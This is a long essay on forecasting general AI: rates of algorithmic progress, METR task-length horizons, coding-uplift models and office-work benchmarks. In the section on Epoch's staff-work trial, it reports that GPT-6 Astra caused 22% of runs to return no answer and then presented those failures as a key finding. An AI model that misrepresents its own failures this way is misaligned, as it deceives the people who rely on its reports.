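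The weak point is k, which is estimated from just twelve models across three generations of Meta's Llama. The original Llama gives a rate of 5 times a year and Llama 2 gives 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, because compute seems to have helped that family less, so more of the progress is attributed to algorithms. Across the three families, the estimates range from 1 time a year, which would mean no progress, to 50.

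Epoch AI now publishes scores from this method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first at 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. But the overall score hides differences between fields. On a version of the index for software engineering, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164, while Astra held the record for maths.

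The faults of the tests also affect the index. Developers can train models to do well on the tests, and the benchmarks in the original paper probably lean towards maths and reasoning. If scores on such tests rise faster than ability at ordinary work, the measured rate of algorithmic progress is too high to use in forecasts of general AI.

### Estimates from 2.5 to 60 times a year

The highest widely cited estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a simpler method. He took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, listed the models that reached each score with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a trend line through them. The median trend line showed the training compute needed for a given score falling 16-fold a year between 2023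 and 2025. A weighted average of the trend lines gave about 60-fold.

The slopes of the separate lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with much less compute. Grok 3 was an inefficient model to start from; the field's algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Without Grok 3, the line is still steeper than 3,000-fold a year, so that model accounts for only part of the problem. Scher also doubts the headline figure and expects about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. One critic called the method unreliable but still predicted roughly a 13-fold fall over the following year at one of the levels.

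Ho's own best guess in February 2026 was 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This includes post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or problem-solver. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) has the lowest recent figure, about 2.5 times a year, which it gets by pooling four estimates. But the main estimate of the four is for the compute needed to *run* a model at a given score, because the paper is about how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could support.

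| Source | What it tracks | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training compute, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute, many benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher | Least training compute at each score, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× (own forecast) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
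| Tadepalli | Mostly the compute to run a model | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

Such figures can mislead even when they agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates that each find a gain of about 3 or 4 times a year, but argues that they describe different things, since two concern the cost of training a model and one concerns the cost of running it.

Still, nearly every method gives a central rate of at least 2.5 times a year, well above the 30% that Cotra assumed. The larger uncertainty is what produced these gains, because that determines whether they would continue if compute growth slowed.

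### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher measured catch-up, the rate at which developers reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability. Forecasting general AI requires an estimate of how much algorithmic improvements raise the ability of the best models, which is a different and probably slower process.

Followers have an advantage because they can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and used about 3% of the compute, excluding the compute that went into the larger model. Followers also know that the goal is achievable, and often know roughly how to achieve it. None of this helps a developer trying to build something better than any existing model.

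Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that matching an existing level of ability came to require far less compute, while advancing the frontier still depended mostly on compute. They compared the scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Methods shared across the field made training 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last parts of that period, or roughly 3.5 times a year. The smallest amount of compute that any major developer needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold, and it fell almost 8,000-fold when they included small developers. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance.

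That last figure is probably too high. It comes from comparing GPT-4.5 with Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best early model in the data, even though OpenAI had already released the much larger GPT-4. Training compute therefore appears to grow nearly 5,000-fold in about two years, compared with about 25-fold on the usual trend. GPT-4.5 is also not a reasoning model, and most of the frontier's progress at that time came from reasoning models. The share for algorithms in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, slightly more than half, seems more believable, although it depends on the doubtful value of k.

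A developer that is catching up needs less compute of its own, but relies more on someone else having spent a great deal first. A forecaster who puts a rate of 60 times a year into the basic formula therefore assumes that leaders can improve as fast as followers can imitate them.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Some improvements help large models a great deal but small ones only a little. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. They replaced modern components of a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the tested components together accounted for less than a tenfold gain,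 and adding other researchers' estimates for untested inventions still left the total under a hundredfold.

The experiments suggest that scale explains most of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as performance improved. Extending the trend to the largest training runs of 2023 gave an advantage of 352-fold. A better balance between model size and amount of data, known as Chinchilla scaling, multiplied the gain by another 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88% of that total comes from two changes whose value depends on scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, attribute progress mostly to many small changes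 that add up.

The paper's figures also show how much this kind of progress depends on compute. If training compute C grows 4.1-fold a year, the advantage of modern Transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. That implies

advantage ∝ C^0.35

so ten times the compute makes the advantage about 2.2 times as large. If compute grew by only a quarter each year, the advantage would grow by just 8%. All of this would register as algorithmic progress even if nobody invented anything. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the same series of models shows a constant twofold advantage and no growth at all.

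The evidence has a serious gap because the study tested models with at most 29 million parameters and, according to Epoch AI, extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the measured difference between the two designs changes by 25%, but that doesn't show that the trend holds so far beyond the data. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning.

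Algorithms have improved quickly at small scale too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. The target stayed the same size, so these gains didn't need ever larger training runs. However, they may not help the largest models. METR (2026) analysed a public contest to train a small GPT-2 as quickly as possible, in which 36 people set 77 records in under two years. It warned that what works there may be very different from what matters for models hundreds of times larger.

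On balance, scale-dependence makes future progress depend more on compute. It also makes promising ideas harder to find, because one that would help a huge model may look useless in a small-scale test.

### Better data

Part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that forecasters should model data separately from compute and algorithms, because few recent purely algorithmic inventions had a massive effect.

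*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the gains from newer training text with the gains from newer model recipes, which cover such things as the network's design and training settings. Patel and Han took a public recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For models trained with 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as using 12 times as much compute. Switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times as much.

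The newest recipe and newest data together gave only about a 15-fold gain over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give about 44-fold. The gains therefore overlap considerably when measured in compute. Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent, which is true of test scores, where adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation. Gundlach and colleagues found the same overlap among network components, which gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold when their separate gains implied 21.7-fold. A forecaster who multiplies published improvements will overestimate progress.

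The experiment was also tiny, with its largest training runs using about one fifty-millionth of the compute that went into Grok 4. Careful filtering helps small models most because they have little capacity to spare for useless text. Large models can absorb more of it, and a developer who filters too strictly runs out of new text and has to reuse what is left. Many improvements to recipes matter because they stop very large training runs from failing, a benefit that a small experiment cannot show. So data may account for less of the progress at the frontier than the 12-to-3.7 split suggests.

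Better data is the strongest reason to think that progress could continue when growth in compute slows. Ho notes that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than inventions that help only at large scale. But most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same scrape of the web, and developers can only improve a fixed stock of text so far by filtering it. After that they need new sources or synthetic data (text generated by models). Generating it takes compute, and if a stronger model has to write it, the gain depends on someone having trained that model. Patel adds in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that the main gains came from better filtering and synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. That would also make the work easier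 for AI to take over.

### Post-training and reasoning

Estimates based on pre-training leave out much of the recent progress. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in late 2024. Epoch AI estimates that on some maths and science tests, the early ones brought a gain equivalent to roughly ten times the pre-training compute, about as large as the gain from the Transformer.

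GPT-5 shows how large such gains can be. It used less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's previous large model, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places it 0.56 units higher. At the paper's average value of k, getting the same improvement from compute alone would have taken about 28 times as much compute.

The same data suggest that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in pace around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Reasoning models may explain this, but the timing fits only loosely because the first of them came some months later. The test also detected a speed-up in 38% of simulations that had none. Better evidence for the role of reasoning is that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

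It is hard for a forecaster to know whether to treat such a gain as a one-time step or as part of a trend. A single tenfold gain measured over two years multiplies the annual rate by about 3.2, so a steady underlying rate of 3 times a year would be measured as nearly 10. Extending that measured rate for ten years would assume an invention as important as reasoning every two years. That could happen, and developers have kept improving post-training since, but public data on post-training compute are too sparse to give a reliable trend.

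Reasoning made progress less dependent on the size of the pre-training run, at least for a while, but a model that thinks for longer uses more compute on every answer. Scher counts only training compute and compares reasoning models at their highest effort, so part of the efficiency gain he measures is a shift in compute from training the model to running it. Training a model to reason also takes compute, and as developers do more of it, it offsets more of what they save on pre-training. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that GPT-6, unlike GPT-5, would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

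### What the growth rate does to the date

The table below applies the basic formula to these disagreements, for illustrative gaps in effective compute of 10⁴, 10⁶ and 10⁸.

| Annual growth | Gap of 10⁴ | Gap of 10⁶ | Gap of 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ×4, algorithms ×6 | 2.9 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| Compute ×4, algorithms ×3 | 3.7 years | 5.6 years | 7.4 years |
| Compute ×1.25, algorithms ×3 | 7.0 years | 10.5 years | 13.9 years |

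Two of the best-known estimates are 3-fold and 6-fold a year, and choosing between them moves the date by less than two years in every column. The bottom row makes a much larger difference because it assumes a severe slowdown, in which compute grows more slowly than chips have recently been getting cheaper.

Errors in the gap and the growth rate multiply. Raising the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁸ doubles the wait, and going from the fastest growth to the slowest makes it 2.4 times as long. A forecaster who is wrong about both could expect general AI in 2.9 years when the right answer is 13.9, almost five times as long.

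The bottom row also assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year when compute has nearly stopped growing. If their progress slowed in proportion to the growth of compute, they would improve by only about 19% a year, and the three waits would be 23, 35 and 46 years. The gains from data and from training small models make it unlikely that progress would slow that much. But the evidence on scale suggests it would slow somewhat, so the wait would probably be longer than the bottom row gives.

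## Task length: from hours of work to general ability

Forecasters who extend the trend in METR's time horizon have to decide what task length would count as the ability to do a person's whole job, but they do not have to estimate how much compute general AI requires.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They have about five years' experience on average, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data for 228 of these tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. People typically made about four attempts at each task, but for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's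 estimate.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program scores the results. METR also looks for runs in which the agent cheated. For each model, it fits a curve that relates success to task length:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's capability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. If β were 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon would be about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

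A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone, and agents usually finish several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The timings are for skilled people who are new to the task, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. A long task has to be one connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

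When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated faster growth, with a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months by November 2026, which is tenfold growth a year. It also reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The rise from one hour to 27 between March 2025 and November 2026 implies a slightly longer doubling time of 4.2 months, but that comparison uses only two points and two different sets of tasks.

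The growth rate of models' task horizons is easier to measure than the horizon of any one model. In January, METR (2026) put the usual error in a model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave the example of Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR's task suite had few very long tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

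In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human timings matter. Plausible errors could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but they changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time might change more if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this. At the current pace, a 2.3-fold error in today's horizon shifts a forecast by only about four months.

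### How long a task has to be

Starting from 27 hours, the wait for a longer horizon is

months = doubling time × log₂(target length / 27 hours)

A work-month is about 167 hours and a work-year about 2,000. The table counts from November 2026.

| Target at 50% success | Doublings needed | If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 2.6 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
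| One work-year | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| Ten work-years | 9.5 | 34 months (autumn 2029) | 67 months (mid-2032) |

The dates span almost five years, although all of them start from the same measurement. A target ten times longer adds a year at the faster pace and nearly two at the slower one. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to a work-month and a work-year in the same way. It presents the results as conditional on the trend continuing, not as a forecast of when AI will replace products.

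A 50% success rate may also be too low a standard for replacing an employee. With the illustrative β of 0.6, requiring 80% success adds 2.3 doublings to every row, or about eight months at the faster pace and sixteen at the slower.

Forecasters have chosen very different targets. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, came with a forecast of when AI would be able to do the coding work of the best AI researchers, much faster and more cheaply. Nikola Jurkovic thought this would require an 80% horizon of a month and a half, while Eli Lifland thought it would require a horizon of ten years. The difference is 80-fold, or 6.3 doublings, which would take almost two years at the current pace.

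The target can also change with the forecaster's impressions. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought the Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists this among the reasons his median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time to four months, and at that pace the lower target brings the date forward by a little over six months. His reason for lowering the target may have been good, but he could not have determined the right target from METR's measurements alone.

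### Whether any finite length is enough

There may be no task length that corresponds to full automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say a serious weakness of their method is that they do not know which time horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

Jobs differ from METR's tasks in more than length. METR points out that its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. A model might complete year-long versions of METR's tasks and still lack what an employee learns from years at a company. How far skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work is a separate question, though Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that time horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are more than thirty times shorter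 than estimates based on METR's trend.

The definition of time horizon also makes it hard to say what horizon would count as full automation. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models a task as n independent steps, each of which the AI fails with probability ε. Its chance of completing the whole task is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so its horizon, the number of steps it can complete with even odds, is about 0.69/ε. An error rate of 1% gives 69 steps, and 0.1% gives 693. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so it can grow without limit, but it becomes infinite only if the AI never fails. Requiring an infinite horizon for full automation would therefore set a stricter standard than companies set for their staff.

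A comparison with people makes more sense, since they also fail more often at longer tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis that fitted curves of the following form to both:

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the overall scale, and a smaller κ means that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Estimates of κ were about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. If a person and a model both have a 50% horizon of 100 hours, these curves give the person about a 20% chance of success on a 1,000-hour task and the model between 0.4% and 6%. On a ten-hour task, the model is more likely to succeed. So even if a model matched people's 50% horizon, people would still do better on the longest projects.

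The same paper warns that the shape of such curves cannot show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a single task. The curves compare different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same shape.

A finite horizon might still be enough, because companies seldom give one person a ten-year task and instead divide big projects into smaller ones. An AI that could divide projects this way would need a shorter horizon for the remaining work, although planning a large project and fitting the pieces together is itself long, connected work. It is therefore reasonable to expect that some finite horizon is enough for coding, but this gives little help in deciding whether that horizon is a month or ten years.

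### Whether each doubling gets easier

The threshold table assumes that every doubling takes as long as the last, which many forecasters doubt. A person who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one, whereas going from one hour to two may require learning to plan. If AI is similar, doublings get easier as tasks get longer, and the horizon grows faster than exponentially.

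The AI Futures Model includes a parameter for this, the doubling-difficulty growth factor. It sets whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before, the same amount, or more. To see what such a parameter does, suppose for simplicity that it applies to time. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the last, n doublings take

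months = T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

The next table starts from 27 hours with a first doubling of 3.6 months.

| Each doubling takes | One work-month | One work-year | Ten work-years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 8.7 months | 17 months | 23 months | 36 months |
| The same time | 9.5 months | 22 months | 34 months | Never |
| 10% more time than the last | 10.3 months | 29 months | 53 months | Never |

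The choice hardly affects the date for a work-month, but it moves the date for ten work-years by two and a half years. In the top row the horizon becomes infinite after three years, because the waits shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time.

The effect is larger in the full model. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa wrote in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that this one parameter could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspected that time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter precisely. His own model leaves out time horizon and has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

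Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis supports Kwa's doubt. They estimated how hard each of METR's tasks was for AI and compared this with how long the task took people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that tasks longer than those METR has tested will follow the earlier pattern, and these could turn out unusually easy or hard. An extrapolation to 2,000 hours depends entirely on how hard these untested tasks are.

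### The dispute over *AI 2027*

In 2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal criticised the model behind *AI 2027* largely on this point. The forecasters had given substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. It started in 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and the first doubling took 4.5 months. The formula above gives an infinite horizon after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, before the end of 2029.

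The date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% figure. As titotal pointed out, the forecaster could start from a horizon of a nanosecond, set the target at a trillion years, and still get an arrival date before 2030. The original model included no uncertainty in the 10% figure, even though that figure had a large effect on the result. It also included a speedup in research from AI, which made the date earlier still.

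Two curves that titotal fitted to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers, matched the past about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months, which shows how little the data constrained the choice between them. Titotal also questioned whether long tasks must get easier for AI. An amateur might finish a week-long job by following tutorials, but a year-long job can take years of experience, and the internet has fewer examples of such work to learn from.

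Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted several corrections, paid titotal a $500 bounty and agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. But he still thought acceleration plausible, especially for very long tasks, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seemed to him much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He also thought that forecasters have to estimate important factors even when they have no data on them. He said that without built-in acceleration, AI that could take over coding would be much less likely to arrive by the end of 2027, but he would still put the chance above 10%.

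titotal was right about the mathematics. A date that barely changes with the starting point or the target may look robust even though the shape of the curve has largely determined it. Lifland's argument about very long tasks is plausible, but it is strongest for task lengths nobody has tested, and it does not explain why the acceleration should be 10% or why it should already have begun in 2025.

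Progress since then has not settled the matter. Between March 2025 and November 2026, the 50% horizon grew about 27-fold. Starting from a 4.5-month doubling time, steady growth would have multiplied it by 22, and the curve titotal criticised by 48. The measured figure is closer to steady growth, but METR's usual margin of error covers both, and the original curve described 80% horizons on an older set of tasks.

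Growth is clearly faster than it was before 2024, which is some evidence for Lifland's side, though a temporary cause could produce the same pattern. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's early 2026 update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) took up a sizeable share of compute spending and developers could no longer scale it up so quickly. As of November 2026, METR's figures showed no slowdown.

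### Forecasting from coding uplift

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues turned to a measure closer to the event they wanted to date. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so their simple model assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially. If U is uplift today, A is the uplift that corresponds to the Automated Coder and D is the doubling time of the gain, then

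months = D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the target is reached in May 2028. The table below shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
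|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Target of 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Target of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Uplift today of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

The target matters less here than for time horizon, because forecasters can narrow it down better. Choosing between 10 and 32, the median in the full AI Futures Model, moves the date by nine months. The 80-fold disagreement over time horizon in *AI 2027* would move it by nearly two years, even at today's fast pace.

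Changes in doubling time also compound less over 4.2 doublings than over 9.5. If each doubling of the uplift gain took 10% less time than the last, the wait would fall from 21 months to 18. If each took 10% longer than the last, it would rise to 25. Under the same two assumptions, the ten-work-year horizon would be 23 or 53 months away.

The weak point is the estimate of uplift today. When uplift is close to 1, a small difference in speed means a large difference in the gain. An uplift of 1.2 is only 15% higher than one of 1.04, but the gain is five times as large. The evidence is also inconsistent. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4, while a METR study published in February found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Staff at an AI company may overestimate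 it. Using the highest of these figures instead of the lowest brings the forecast date forward by two and a half years.

Some of that gap is due to the passage of time. If uplift was 1.2 in February and the gain doubled every five months, uplift would have reached about 1.46 by August, and the model would give November 2028. Better studies could narrow the rest of the gap now, but nobody can check how long a horizon the Automated Coder needs until AI gets much closer to that level.

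The doubling time is based on similar evidence. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because the model in use during the later survey was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. If staff exaggerate by a constant proportion, the estimated growth rate is still about right, but if they exaggerate more as their enthusiasm grows, it is too high. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he deferred to researchers who thought the gain was growing more slowly.

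### How much the agreement between methods is worth

Lifland and colleagues also tried a third method, extrapolating AI companies' revenue. They were surprised that time horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and considered this somewhat encouraging.

The agreement between the three methods is modest evidence. In the full model, they differ only in how they set the effective compute that the Automated Coder requires. They share everything else, including the growth of compute and the effect of AI on research, so a mistake there would move all three dates together. The measures also overlap, since better coding agents lengthen time horizons, speed up engineers and bring in revenue. The same few people chose the inputs, and they had a good idea of what dates to expect.

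The forecasters differed more than their methods seemed to. After weighing all three methods, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027 for the Automated Coder, Halstead gave January 2029 and Lifland gave January 2030. Lifland's 90th percentile was 2070.

Within three months, new evidence contradicted part of the model that the three methods shared. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from a METR report on Anthropic that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%. The agreement between the methods had not revealed this problem, and the new evidence pointed towards earlier dates.

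## The gap between narrow and general ability

Forecasts based on task length mostly concern software engineering and AI research. General AI would also have to do the rest of people's cognitive work, and current models' abilities are very uneven. In November 2026, Patel pointed out that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but could not do a video editor's job.

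There are three gaps between narrow and general ability. The first is between subjects, since skill at proving theorems may not carry over to editing video. The second is between well-specified tests and messy work. A computer can verify every step of a proof, but a good video edit depends on judgement and on preferences that the client may never have written down. The third is between a trained model and a worker who learns on the job. A human editor learns a client's preferences over months of working together, whereas a model learns little that lasts once its training ends.

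AI could close one of these gaps without closing the others. A model might pass the final exam in every university subject and still be a poor employee. Another could learn new jobs quickly without being good at all of them from the start.

### What each definition requires

| Milestone | Works across subjects | Copes with messy work | Learns on the job | Does physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
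| Automated Coder | No | In software | Partly, in software | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | No | In AI research | In AI research | No |
| AGI at the level of the median human | Most subjects | Most tasks | As well as an ordinary employee | No |
| General AI that does nearly all cognitive work | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full automation of labour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The milestones that forecasters expect soonest require the least generality. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to cope with everything that goes wrong in AI research, but it could be useless at tax law. The entries for learning are the most debatable, because the definitions specify the results an AI must achieve but not how it achieves them. A developer might make up for poor learning by retraining a model every week on records of its work.

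### Freelance projects and office work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on paid online work. Its 240 projects, most of them past freelance jobs, span 23 categories, including architecture, product design and data analysis. The average project took a professional 29 hours and cost about $630. An agent receives the brief and input files and produces the finished work. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's version.

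In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In these scores, the ratio of successes to failures rose from about 1:39 to about 7:10 in just over a year. That is a 27-fold increase, or a doubling roughly every two and a half months. If that pace continued, the score would pass 90% by about September 2027. It might not continue, because the remaining projects could be hard for reasons that the recent improvements don't address.

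Better test conditions explain some of the rise. The first agents had only an hour per project and little of the right software. By mid-2026, each had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised its drafts. But *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the evaluators had extended the time limit and installed more software. Most of the later rise therefore probably came from better models.

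The results also complicate forecasts based on time horizon, which assume that AI fails more often on tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern on the index. Models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Extending METR's trend to tasks that take a work-year may therefore be much more informative about software than about work such as music transcription.

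Other tests of office work show the same unevenness. In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations, which mostly involve research and writing and take people about seven hours each. The best score was 30% on APEX-Agents, whose tasks in banking, consulting and law take about two hours each. Part of the difference comes from test design, because APEX-Agents was built from tasks that models found hard, with the relevant files hidden among irrelevant ones. But real offices also contain many irrelevant files, so the lower score may be a better guide to how models would perform there.

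Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI can handle much of what makes real work messy. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to people, physical labour or a long wait to see whether the work had succeeded. The agent receives everything it needs at the start and submits its work once. For these reasons, Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that professionals delegate more of their tasks to AI, not that AI does their whole jobs.

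Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for a human employee. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees.

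A score of 65% can overstate how close AI is to doing a job. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65%, it would almost never complete the whole task, but it would succeed 36% of the time at 95% and 82% of the time at 99%. Real failures tend to cluster, so success probably rises less steeply than this, but the example shows how AI can improve for years without replacing anyone and then take over a lot of work quickly. Epoch AI has already removed one task, basic chart-making, from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

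### From more code to more software

Programmers have used AI heavily for long enough that researchers can measure its effect on their output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

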